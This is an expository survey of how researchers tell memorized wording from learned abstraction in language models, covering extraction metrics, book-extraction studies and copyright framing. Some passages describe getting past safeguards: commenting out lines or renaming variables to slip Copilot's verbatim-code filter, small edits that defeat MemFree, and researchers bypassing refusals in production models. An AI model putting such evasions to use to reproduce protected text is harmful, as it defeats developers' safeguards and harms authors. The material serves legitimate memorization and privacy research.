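# Telling Apart Memorized Expression and Learned Abstraction in Language Models

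## What separates stored wording from learned abstraction

Language models produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. They learn to do this from very large collections of documents, many of them from the web, and sometimes reproduce passages from them word for word. Researchers speak of memorization when a model has stored a particular passage, and of generalization when it has learned something that also holds for text outside its training data. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, define memorization as knowledge of specific data points, such as a particular combination of tokens, and generalization as knowledge of the process that produced the data. The same behaviour can often come from either, but unlearning (removing the effect of chosen data from a trained model) and audits for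 copyright and privacy depend on knowing which one produced it.

### How a model produces text

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Fifty tokens are roughly 37 English words (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). Given any sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, a model trained on fairy tales will probably rank "time" first after "once upon a" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*).

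These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how strongly the units of its neural network affect one another. During training, a program runs the model over the documents, compares its predictions with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The training loss measures the remaining error. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss does not depend on how the model arrived at its prediction, so the model can lower its loss on a sentence either by storing the sentence or by learning a rule from which it follows.

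To test a model on a passage, researchers usually split it in two. They give the model the opening part, the prefix, and examine how it handles the continuation, the suffix. The probability of the whole suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

P(suffix | prefix) = P(y₁ | prefix) × P(y₂ | prefix, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prefix, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Generating text also requires a rule for choosing among the candidate tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so a given prefix produces the same output every time. Other procedures draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. If each of 50 suffix tokens has probability 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces the suffix on every run, while random drawing reproduces it about once in 200 attempts (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005).

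Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, point out that even the people who build models typically cannot say where in the weights a given piece of information is stored. Most research therefore works from outputs, which is why Cooper insists on distinguishing memorization from extraction. A passage is memorized if the model's weights encode it in some form, and extracted if someone has got the model to reproduce it in its outputs. A model may well have memorized text that nobody has managed to extract.

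### One output, three causes

Suppose a school textbook contains the sentences "A train covers 60 miles in 2 hours. Its average speed is 30 miles per hour." A model trained on the book is given the text up to "speed is" and outputs "30 miles per hour". It may have stored the passage. It may have produced likely text without using the distance or time, since a round number followed by "miles per hour" is a good guess after those words, and 30 is a common number. Or it may have learned to divide distance by time.

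The printed words are identical in all three cases. If the 60 were changed to 84, only a model that divides could reliably get 42. If the textbook were removed from the training data, only the model that relied on storing it should lose the answer. The original output shows neither difference, so separating the causes requires a second observation from another prompt, a comparison text, a differently trained model or the weights themselves.

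In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, on passages from Wikipedia. With greedy decoding, the model completed the last ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the passages in its training data. It did the same about 24% as often for comparable passages outside the training data. The matches outside the training data cannot be memorization, so a researcher who counted every match on the training passages as stored text would have overcounted substantially.

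Saying that models contain only statistical patterns, never texts, does not separate stored wording from learned abstraction, because the word "pattern" covers both. As Cooper and Grimmelmann point out, the concept of a cat and the style of an oil painting are patterns, but a sufficiently detailed pattern also describes one particular document perfectly.

An artificial language can make the distinction exact. Wang and colleagues built one with 60 tokens in six categories of ten and a grammar that allows two million six-token sentences. A model that had learned only the grammar would give each legal sentence a probability of one in two million. If a training sentence gets a higher probability, the excess must come from knowledge of that sentence. Early in training, models of three sizes moved towards one in two million on both training and unseen sentences. The smallest model stayed near that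 value. The largest went on to give training sentences increasingly high probabilities, while its probabilities for unseen legal sentences fell. The shift from learning the grammar to storing sentences was gradual.

Nobody has written down a comparable grammar for English, so nobody knows the probability that "generalization alone" would give to an English sentence. Web text adds another difficulty because much of it exists in many copies. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that common training sets contain large clusters of near-duplicates, which dominate the memorization that researchers detect in generated text. Developers now routinely remove duplicates before training, as Gan, Ren and colleagues describe in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), though the compilers of some early collections had the resources to do so only for the noisiest parts. Exact matching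 also misses fuzzy duplicates, texts that overlap heavily without being identical, and models can piece a passage together from several of these. It is therefore hard to establish that a text appeared only once in a model's training data, and a model can store a wording that doesn't come from any single document.

### Expression, ideas and the ground between them

Copyright lawyers have long used a related distinction between ideas and their expression. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, written for federal trials in the western United States, begins: "Only the expression of an idea or fact can be copyrighted." Anyone may use procedures, concepts and discoveries, as well as the names and addresses in a telephone directory.

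Here, expression means the particular wording of a text, as opposed to the ideas, facts or plot it conveys. Abstraction means something a model has learned that applies beyond any single training text, such as a rule, a concept or a procedure. The legal sense of "expression" is wider, since a writer can take protected expression without copying a single sentence. In *Nichols v Universal Pictures Co* (1930), the American judge Learned Hand compared a stage play with a silent film and observed that "a great number of patterns of increasing generality" will fit any play as one leaves out more of the incident. Protection stops at some point in that series, but Hand wrote that "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can" (quoted in Marquette Law School's *Learned Hand*). His analysis relied on summaries of the two plots and, as Litman noted in *Silent Similarity* (2015),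 examined neither the play's dialogue nor the film's images.

Many things a model can learn fall between exact wording and general rules. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of memorization in language models, lists verbatim text, facts, ideas and algorithms, and writing styles as separate kinds of thing that a model can memorize. Facts are especially hard to classify. One common representation of a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris), which contains no sentence. A model that holds the triple can use it to answer a question phrased in words that never occurred in training. A fact resembles an abstraction in that respect, but it is as specific as a quotation and can't be derived from a rule.

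A correct answer also does not show how the model reached it. Hartmann and colleagues imagine training documents that say one person is a student of another, and that the second is a professor at a certain university. A model may then correctly name the university where the first person studies, even though no document states this.

### Six test cases

Six cases will serve to compare the methods. In each, suppose that the model has produced the output in question.

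1. The random string: a sequence of random characters that occurred once in the training data.
2. The licence header: the standard legal notice at the top of thousands of software files.
3. The counting sequence: 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 1000.
4. The famous first page: the opening of a well-known novel, which many websites quote.
5. The capital of France: the fact that it is Paris.
6. The retold plot: the story of a particular novel, told in new words.

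A long string of random digits is the clearest case of stored wording. If a model outputs one that appeared in its training data, nothing it learned about language or the world could have produced it. Hartmann and colleagues explain that researchers therefore plant sentences of the form "The random number is …" in training data and then check how much more probability the model assigns to the planted number than to other random numbers. This avoids arguments about what the model ought to have learned.

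Almost everyone puts the counting sequence at the abstraction end. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) object to calling it even a grey area of memorization, since a model can produce the numbers without having trained on that exact list. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for treating it separately in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, where they sorted the passages that the Pythia models reproduce exactly. The smallest model, with 70 million weights, continued counting and repeating patterns almost as well as the largest, with 12 billion. Rare passages that fit no such pattern grew from 4.49% of the reproduced examples to 11.34%. If counting depended on storing lists, we would expect the ability to count to grow with model size in the same way.

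Researchers disagree about the licence header. Prashanth and colleagues treat it as a form of memorization they call recitation, because the model reproduces an exact legal text that no rule generates. But deleting any one of the files containing the header would change nothing, and the paper on counterfactual memorization calls reproductions of this kind "uninteresting". Both judgements seem reasonable, because the first concerns whether the model has stored the wording and the second whether that depends on a particular document.

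The famous first page raises the same doubt about origin, since the model may have gotten the text from the book, from sites that quote it, or from both. It seems clear that the text is stored. Lemley and Cooper report that Llama 3.1 70B, an openly downloadable model from Meta, generated a near-exact copy of the whole first Harry Potter novel from a short snippet of its opening, and hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from the first sentence. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data. Fluency in English is evidently not enough to reproduce a novel, but it does help, which makes it harder to judge how much a model has memorized. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of an English speaker and a German speaker who both memorize a German paragraph. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words anyway, and so relies less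 on memory to recite it.

Whether a model has memorized the capital of France depends on what "memorized" means. People who use the word for retaining arbitrary facts will say it has, while people who use it for copying words will say it hasn't, since no particular sentence is involved. Neither group is obviously wrong.

The retold plot is harder still, because a search for matching words finds nothing even though the sequence of events belongs to one book. In the failed attempt on *Sandman Slim*, the model wrote its own continuation but named the hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned. It had retained a detail specific to the novel without reproducing the novel's sentences. Hand declined to draw a line that would settle whether a fuller retelling amounts to copying.

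### What a good measure has to do

A measure should first give the right answers on the cases. To be of any use, it must separate the random string from the counting sequence. Where people disagree about a case, the measure need not settle the question, but it should be clear whether it detects the presence of a wording, dependence on one document, or knowledge of some content. Existing measures give conflicting results. Ghosh and colleagues followed three strings of different frequency through the same training process. A fixed threshold on the loss marked the most frequent string as memorized first, whereas measures that compare the model with one trained without the string marked it last.

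A yes-or-no answer to whether an output is memorized will often be too coarse, because memorization and abstraction can both contribute to it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that memorization and generalization emerge at roughly the same time in early training. Memorizing particulars can also protect a general rule. In an example from the essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, a model that stores the penguin as an exception need not distort what it has learned about other birds.

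Second, the measure must work on a single named text, because an author wants to know about one novel and a patient about one medical record. Published estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences do not show whether a model memorized a particular text. Lemley and Cooper warn that even as averages, these figures hold only for particular models, datasets and extraction procedures.

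Finally, the measure has to be practical to run on a large model. The most direct way to learn what a text contributed is to compare the model with one retrained without that text. Ghosh and colleagues found that this took so much computation, even in controlled experiments, that they used a similar unseen string in place of the retrained model. Retraining a commercial model once per disputed text is infeasible. Checking whether a model completes a passage word for word takes far less computation and works on any text. However, this check falls short on the first requirement, because the counting sequence passes it as easily as the random string does.

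## Verbatim reproduction

Researchers most often test for memorization by checking whether a model completes a passage word for word. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain a k-token prefix p followed directly by s, and the model outputs s when given p under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. The definition sets no minimum length, but most researchers use a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each, according to the survey by Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*.

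A continuation that differs from the expected suffix counts as a failure, even if it also occurs in the training data. This matters for text that exists in many variants. For passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of the outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% occurred somewhere in the training data.

In an earlier definition, from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), a string counted as extractable if any prompt made it the model's most likely continuation. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, who wrote the paper, recognized that many models will repeat a sentence when told to, so any sentence could qualify. They avoided this problem by using only short prompts. The 2022 definition instead requires the prompt to be the text that preceded the passage in the training data, which seldom contains the passage itself.

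An outsider seldom has that text, however. Satvaty and colleagues note that later authors therefore call memorization "discoverable" when the tester supplies the original prefix, and "extractable" when someone could obtain the text without the training data. The 2020 experiment looked for the extractable kind. The researchers generated 600,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-2, some starting from snippets of web text, and picked out 1,800 that looked memorized, for instance because GPT-2 gave them a much higher probability than a smaller model did. With web searches and help from OpenAI, they confirmed that 604 contained text from the training data. These included people's contact details and long random identifiers, some of which had appeared in only one training document.

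Prompting a model with original prefixes finds far more memorized text. Carlini and colleagues used this method to estimate that at least 1% of the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection, was extractable from the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J.

### Model size, duplication and prefix length

The 2022 experiments established three regularities. They tested four models of the GPT-Neo family, all trained on the Pile, ranging from 125 million weights to 6 billion (GPT-J). The researchers deliberately included many passages that appear many times in the training data, so their percentages are much higher than for typical text, and only the trends matter.

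Each tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points to the share of suffixes the models reproduced exactly. Models were also more likely to reproduce passages with more copies in the training data, although they reproduced a few that had hardly any. Longer prefixes increased the share too. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. The share rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size, number of copies, and prefix length. Better prediction alone could not explain the effect of size, since a GPT-2 model that had never trained on the Pile completed only about 6% of the same passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

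A model's failure to reproduce a passage is weak evidence that it has not stored the passage, because a longer prefix might succeed. If the model reproduces a passage from a 450-token prompt but not from a 50-token one, the passage was stored in both cases, since the weights are the same.

The regularities hold best within one family of models. Meta's OPT models were trained on data that overlapped with the Pile, but the 66-billion-parameter OPT reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether this was because Meta had removed duplicates or because the data differed in some other way. Google's T5 models, which learn by filling in blanks, reproduced passages that appeared about 140 times in their training data more often than passages that appeared 159 to 196 times. Most of the passages in the first group were mainly white space, which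 is easy to predict, so correct predictions were counted as memorization.

### From yes or no to a probability

The systems people use often draw tokens at random instead of decoding greedily, and a user can always ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. They start from the probability of the whole suffix given the prefix, which is the product of its token probabilities, and call it p_z. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p_z, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ, so

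P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ

A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this value is at least p. To check this, it is enough to run the model once over the complete passage and multiply the probabilities it gives the correct tokens, instead of generating n outputs.

Small differences in per-token probability become very large differences in the probability of a 50-token suffix. If each token has probability 0.98, the suffix has probability 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36, and ten attempts will produce it at least once about 99% of the time. At 0.90 per token, the case worked out earlier, the suffix has a probability of about 0.5%, so ten attempts succeed about 5% of the time, and a 95% chance of success takes roughly 580 attempts. Greedy decoding returns the suffix exactly in both cases, because any token with a probability above one half must be the most probable one. It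 would do so even at 0.51 per token, where random sampling would produce the suffix about twice in a quadrillion attempts.

Greedy decoding can also miss passages that are easy to obtain by random sampling. Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B in which every token of the suffix was the model's most probable one except the 37th, which was the second most probable. Greedy decoding took a different token at that position and never returned to the passage. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produced the full suffix with probability 16.2%.

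The two methods can therefore give quite different results for the same model. On 10,000 examples from the Enron collection of company emails, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% under greedy decoding. With enough random attempts, the share rose to 9.04%. But when only passages with at least an even chance of being reproduced were counted, the share did not reach 1.3% until about 17 attempts. The method also affected how models ranked, since Pythia 1B reproduced more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under random drawing.

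### Two hundred books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied the probabilistic test to individual books. They tested 14 publicly downloadable models on 200 titles from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They sampled half the titles at random and chose the other half to include popular books, obscure books, and works by authors who were suing Meta.

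The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. For each window, they computed the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce the other 50 (the suffix) exactly. They counted a suffix as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires the token probabilities to average about 87%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix. Because the windows overlap heavily, each character has many chances to be counted.

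Most models had memorized little of most books by this measure, but the exceptions were extreme. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but practically all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim* at two stricter thresholds, for three models trained on both books.

| Model | Harry Potter, probability at least 1% | Harry Potter, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
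|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The regularities from 2022 poorly predict a model's coverage of a single book. Pythia 12B is by far the smallest of the three models, but at the 50% threshold it had the highest coverage of *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size covered 3.9% and 5.8%. Popularity probably explains part of the difference between books, since popular ones have more copies and quotations on the web. But the researchers say that nobody fully understands why models memorize some texts and not others. Longer prefixes still increased coverage. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

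High coverage does not mean that a user could obtain the book, because the test feeds the model genuine text before every suffix. Anyone using it to copy a novel would already need to have much of the novel. The near-exact copy of Harry Potter mentioned earlier came from a different procedure. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the first six tokens of the opening chapter, and the model then continued from its own output. They used beam search, a deterministic method that keeps several candidate continuations and picks the one with the highest overall probability. They intervened only to insert a heading whenever the model would have stopped at the end of a chapter. The output was as long as the 304-page book and scored 0.992 for similarity to it, where 1 is a perfect match. They did not find this to be typical of other books.

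The 0.1% threshold was very cautious. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues set a separate threshold for each book, using the most probable passage in a newer book by the same author that the model could not have seen. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. However, only 12.3% of the novel is almost certain to appear within 100,000 attempts per passage. The least probable memorized passages have a probability of about 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to be reasonably sure of generating one. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractably memorized only if its probability is too high for prediction to explain and it would appear within a realistic number of attempts.

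### Production models

Companies that sell access to a model usually hide its token probabilities and add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems in August and September 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They tried to extract thirteen books, choosing most of them because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily. In the main runs, they supplied only a short piece of each book's opening. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued it when asked, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

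Without access to probabilities, the researchers had to compare the output with the book. They counted only matching blocks of at least 100 words and allowed small gaps within a block. The table gives the longest block, in words, for four of the books.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 6,658 | 821 | 9,070 | 6,337 |
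| *Frankenstein* | 8,732 | 474 | 448 | 275 |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 | 205 | 571 | 1,816 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 | 0 | 138 | 836 |

Together, the blocks made up 95.8% of the Harry Potter novel for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts yielded 10% of a book or less.

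These figures can't be used to rank the models by how much text they have memorized, because the researchers adjusted the settings separately for each system. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect the refusal more than how much it memorized. The researchers set all four systems to minimize randomness, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary user would see the same text.

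All four companies have since released newer models, and by the end of November 2025 Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. The results establish that commercial models of 2025 contained long stretches of particular books, but the newer models would have to be tested separately.

### From exact output to stored wording

Researchers commonly treat a long exact match as proof that a model has stored the wording. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

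1. The model output a long passage that matches the source exactly.
2. The wording did not come from the prompt, a search tool or anything else outside the model.
3. A model that had trained on no copy of the passage would be very unlikely to produce it.

If all three hold, the wording must have entered the weights during training, because the model has nothing else to draw on. To conclude that the model got the wording from one particular document takes a further premise:

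4. No other document in the training data contains the passage.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and the usual reason for believing that premise is the length of the match. Suppose a model that had never seen a passage gave each correct token a probability of one half. It would produce ten tokens of the passage about once in a thousand attempts, but 50 tokens only about once in 10¹⁵. Accordingly, in the Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2, Cooper and colleagues found almost no exact matches on unseen passages once they lengthened the suffix from ten tokens to 50.

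The counting sequence is a counterexample to premise 3. After "1, 2, 3" every later token is nearly certain, so even a long continuation can be probable. A thousand tokens at 0.999 each have a joint probability of 0.37. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 would readily list the numbers from 1 to 100, and they set such outputs aside as trivial. A long match supports the conclusion only if the passage is also hard to predict, which the match alone cannot establish. Cooper and colleagues would not use the word "extraction" until someone has compared the passage's probability with that of similar text from outside the training data.

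The licence header satisfies premise 3, provided that "no copy" means none at all, but it violates premise 4. GPT-2 could reproduce the entire MIT licence, a standard notice for free software, but licences of this kind occurred thousands of times in its training data. The match shows that the model has stored the licence, but not whether it trained on any given file.

A famous first page has the same weakness, which the book experiments illustrate. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet Cooper and colleagues extracted four passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from it. All four were widely copied quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Someone who saw only the matches might have concluded that Microsoft had trained the model on Coates's book.

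The random string satisfies all four premises. The answer naming the capital of France fails premise 1 because one word is too short to count as a long match. The retold plot also fails premise 1, however closely it follows the novel. When GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a scene with the book's characters and many of its events, but Ahmed and colleagues found no block of matching text and scored it zero.

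## Near-verbatim copies and retellings

An exact-match test gives the same negative result for a model that reproduces a whole page with one comma changed, a model that retells the page in new words, and a model that never trained on it. Researchers therefore also use approximate measures, which score how much of a source's wording an output shares. These measures work well for copies with small changes but miss retellings. To detect retellings, researchers have started to compare events, characters and style.

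### How small changes defeat exact matching

In 2022, GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, had an optional filter that blocked suggestions that overlapped with public code for about 150 characters. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tried to get around it with a famous square-root routine from the video game Quake. When they gave Copilot the original opening, the filter stopped it from completing the routine. But when they put a comment sign in front of every line, Copilot wrote out the whole routine as comments. When they translated the variable names into French, it supplied the same code with French names.

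GitHub had not published how the filter worked, so the researchers built a stricter one, called MemFree, for the GPT-Neo models. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a run of ten tokens that occurs at least ten times in the Pile. If so, the model must choose another. The models still sometimes produced near copies of the source, with a misspelled word, different spacing or "&" for "and". One small change every ten tokens was enough to get past the filter. Many of these near copies were lists of numbers, so the counting sequence is as much of a problem for approximate matching as for exact matching.

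### Scoring an approximate match

The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ number of tokens)

If the model substitutes 10 tokens in a correct suffix of 50, the score is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8, which passes a threshold of 0.75. A paraphrase that changes 40 of the 50 tokens scores 0.2 and fails, although it carries the same content.

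The simpler Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. It works for substitutions, but if the model leaves out the third word, every later word shifts one place earlier and nearly all of them count as errors. The Levenshtein distance would be two, counting one deletion and one insertion at the end to restore the length.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the source is "the cat sat on the old mat" and the output is "the cat lay on the mat", the longest common subsequence is the five words "the cat on the mat". These make up 5/7 of the source and 5/6 of the output. The two fractions are usually combined by taking their harmonic mean, which here is 0.77.

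Ippolito and colleagues mainly used BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts matching runs of one to four tokens. The score depends on where the changes fall. If the 10 substitutions in the example all come at the end of the suffix, BLEU is about 0.79, but if they fall on every fifth token it is about 0.46, because few runs of four tokens still match. The edit-distance score is 0.8 in both cases. The researchers counted a passage as memorized if BLEU exceeded 0.75, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. They found up to twice as many memorized passages this way as with exact matching, but warned that human readers might not regard all of them as copies.

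None of these scores suits a whole book, since an output can contain long copied stretches between pages of new text. The study of commercial models by Ahmed and colleagues used a measure called near-verbatim recall, which they computed as follows:

1. Find all runs of words that match exactly and come in the same order in the book and the output.
2. Join neighbouring runs if at most two words separate them, then discard anything shorter than 20 words.
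3. Join what remains across gaps of up to ten words, then discard anything shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words and divide by the number of words in the book.

The joins also require the gaps in the two texts to be of similar length. Matching runs of 60 and 45 words form a block and add 105 words to the count if eight altered words separate them, but neither run is counted if the gap is 12 altered words. The measure also misses passages the model reproduces out of order. Ahmed and colleagues accepted these omissions because they did not know what the companies had trained on and wanted to count only text that a model could hardly have produced by coincidence.

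### The probability of a near-copy

A model that draws tokens at random may have many slightly different versions of a passage within reach. To get the probability that it will produce any of them, one has to add up their separate probabilities:

P(near-copy) = sum of P(v | prefix) over every continuation v within the allowed distance of the suffix

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change at most two tokens in a 50-token suffix. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) avoid checking every variant by running beam search with 20 candidates and adding up the probabilities of the final continuations that lie within five edits of the source. The sum is a lower bound on the probability that the model generates a near-verbatim copy.

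They applied this to OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% of the suffixes exactly and 1.62% within five edits. When they counted every suffix with a probability of at least 0.1%, the rates were 1.42% for exact copies and 2.57% for near-copies. On Wikipedia text written after the model's training, the rates stayed near zero, so allowing five edits in 50 tokens evidently lets in little text that the model merely predicted well.

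Exact matching misses some copied passages entirely. In tests of Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages reached the 0.1% threshold only when near-copies counted. For 1,289 of them, the probability of an exact copy was zero, because the sampling procedure allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step and at least one correct token was not among them. In one case, the model's version differed from the source by one space after a dash, and the probability of a near-copy was 0.777. The researchers suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel or learned how punctuation and spelling commonly vary.

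### Mosaic memory

If the model learned *Gatsby* from several editions, it stored the wording from texts that were not identical. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested how much such fuzzy duplicates help a model memorize a passage. They generated 200 artificial passages of 100 tokens and planted a random half of them in a collection of public-domain books. Each planted passage appeared once in its original form and nine times in altered versions. They then trained existing models further on these books.

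They measured memorization with membership inference, which judges from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. The better this separated the planted passages from those they had left out, the more the model had memorized. They repeated the training with different numbers of exact copies to work out how many would have had the same effect as the altered versions. From this they calculated the contribution of a single altered version, on a scale where an exact copy counts as 1 and a text with no effect as 0. The table shows results for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

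| Change to the 100-token passage | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Insert one random token after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Replace 10 tokens with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| Replace 10 tokens with random ones | 0.54 |
| Replace 15 tokens with random ones | 0.43 |
| Replace 50 tokens with plausible ones | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase with GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase with Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase with Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

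Two copies with a tenth of their tokens changed therefore together added more to memorization than one exact copy. The other three models, from Google, Microsoft and Meta, gave similar results when tokens were replaced.

Preserving the meaning made little difference. A version with 15 random words in it, which may hardly make sense, contributed more than any of the fluent paraphrases. Among the paraphrases, those that shared the most four-token runs with the original contributed most. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this memory is mainly of particular tokens, not of meaning. They caution that they only continued the training of small models, and that larger models trained from scratch might behave differently. Their test also measures only the probability a model gives to the original wording, so a model could have learned all the content of the paraphrases without this showing in the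 score.

Fuzzy duplicates are common in real training data. The researchers searched SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens from which its compilers had already removed near-identical documents. They picked passages that still occurred about 1,000 times word for word. Extrapolating from a scan of 5% of the collection, they estimated that each passage had roughly 4,000 further versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. One source is Wikipedia's articles on French communes, which follow a template and differ in little except the name and a few details. Licence headers must be another, because each copy names a different owner and year.

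Even if a search finds the exact passage in only one document, dozens of near-copies may have helped the model memorize it. Developers often delete repeated stretches of 50 tokens or more, but the researchers estimate that this would still leave about 2,500 versions of each passage that differ from it by 20 edits or fewer.

### Plot, characters and style

*CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure copying that does not depend on shared wording. GPT-4 listed about twenty important events from each of the plot summaries of 118 in-copyright novels in CliffsNotes, a series of study guides. The model under test was then asked to write an original story from an opening based on one of the events. A smaller language model, Flan-T5-XL, judged which of the listed events occurred in the story, and a program searched for the characters' names, ignoring any in the prompt.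 A story counted as copying events if it contained more than five of the listed events, and as copying characters if it contained more than three of the names.

In a separate test on 16 books, the models continued 200-word passages, and a continuation counted as near-exact if its ROUGE-L score against the next 50 words of the book exceeded 0.8. The table gives the share of outputs that passed each threshold.

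| Model | Near-exact text | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

MemFree removed almost all the near-verbatim text from Llama 3 70B's output, but the output still contained almost as many copied events and characters. GPT-4 Turbo copied less text than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more of the plots. A low score for copied wording is therefore weak evidence that a model copies little content.

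The event scores are less reliable than the others. When human annotators checked a sample, they agreed with 68% of the events that Flan-T5-XL had found, compared with 93% of the character names. Even a correct match doesn't establish where the model learned the event. Many online reviews and study guides describe the plots of popular novels, so a model could pass the threshold without having trained on the novel. Retellings are also harder to detect from a model's internal states. *ISACL* (2025) used those states to predict whether a model would leak copyrighted text, and reports lower accuracy for paraphrased copying than for literal copying.

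European copyright law can also protect an author's stylistic choices. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) introduces PSALM, a scoring system based on this protection. Six of its measures assess similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, sequence of scenes and world-building. Four more cover possible defences, such as parody, quotation or the use of stock elements of the genre.

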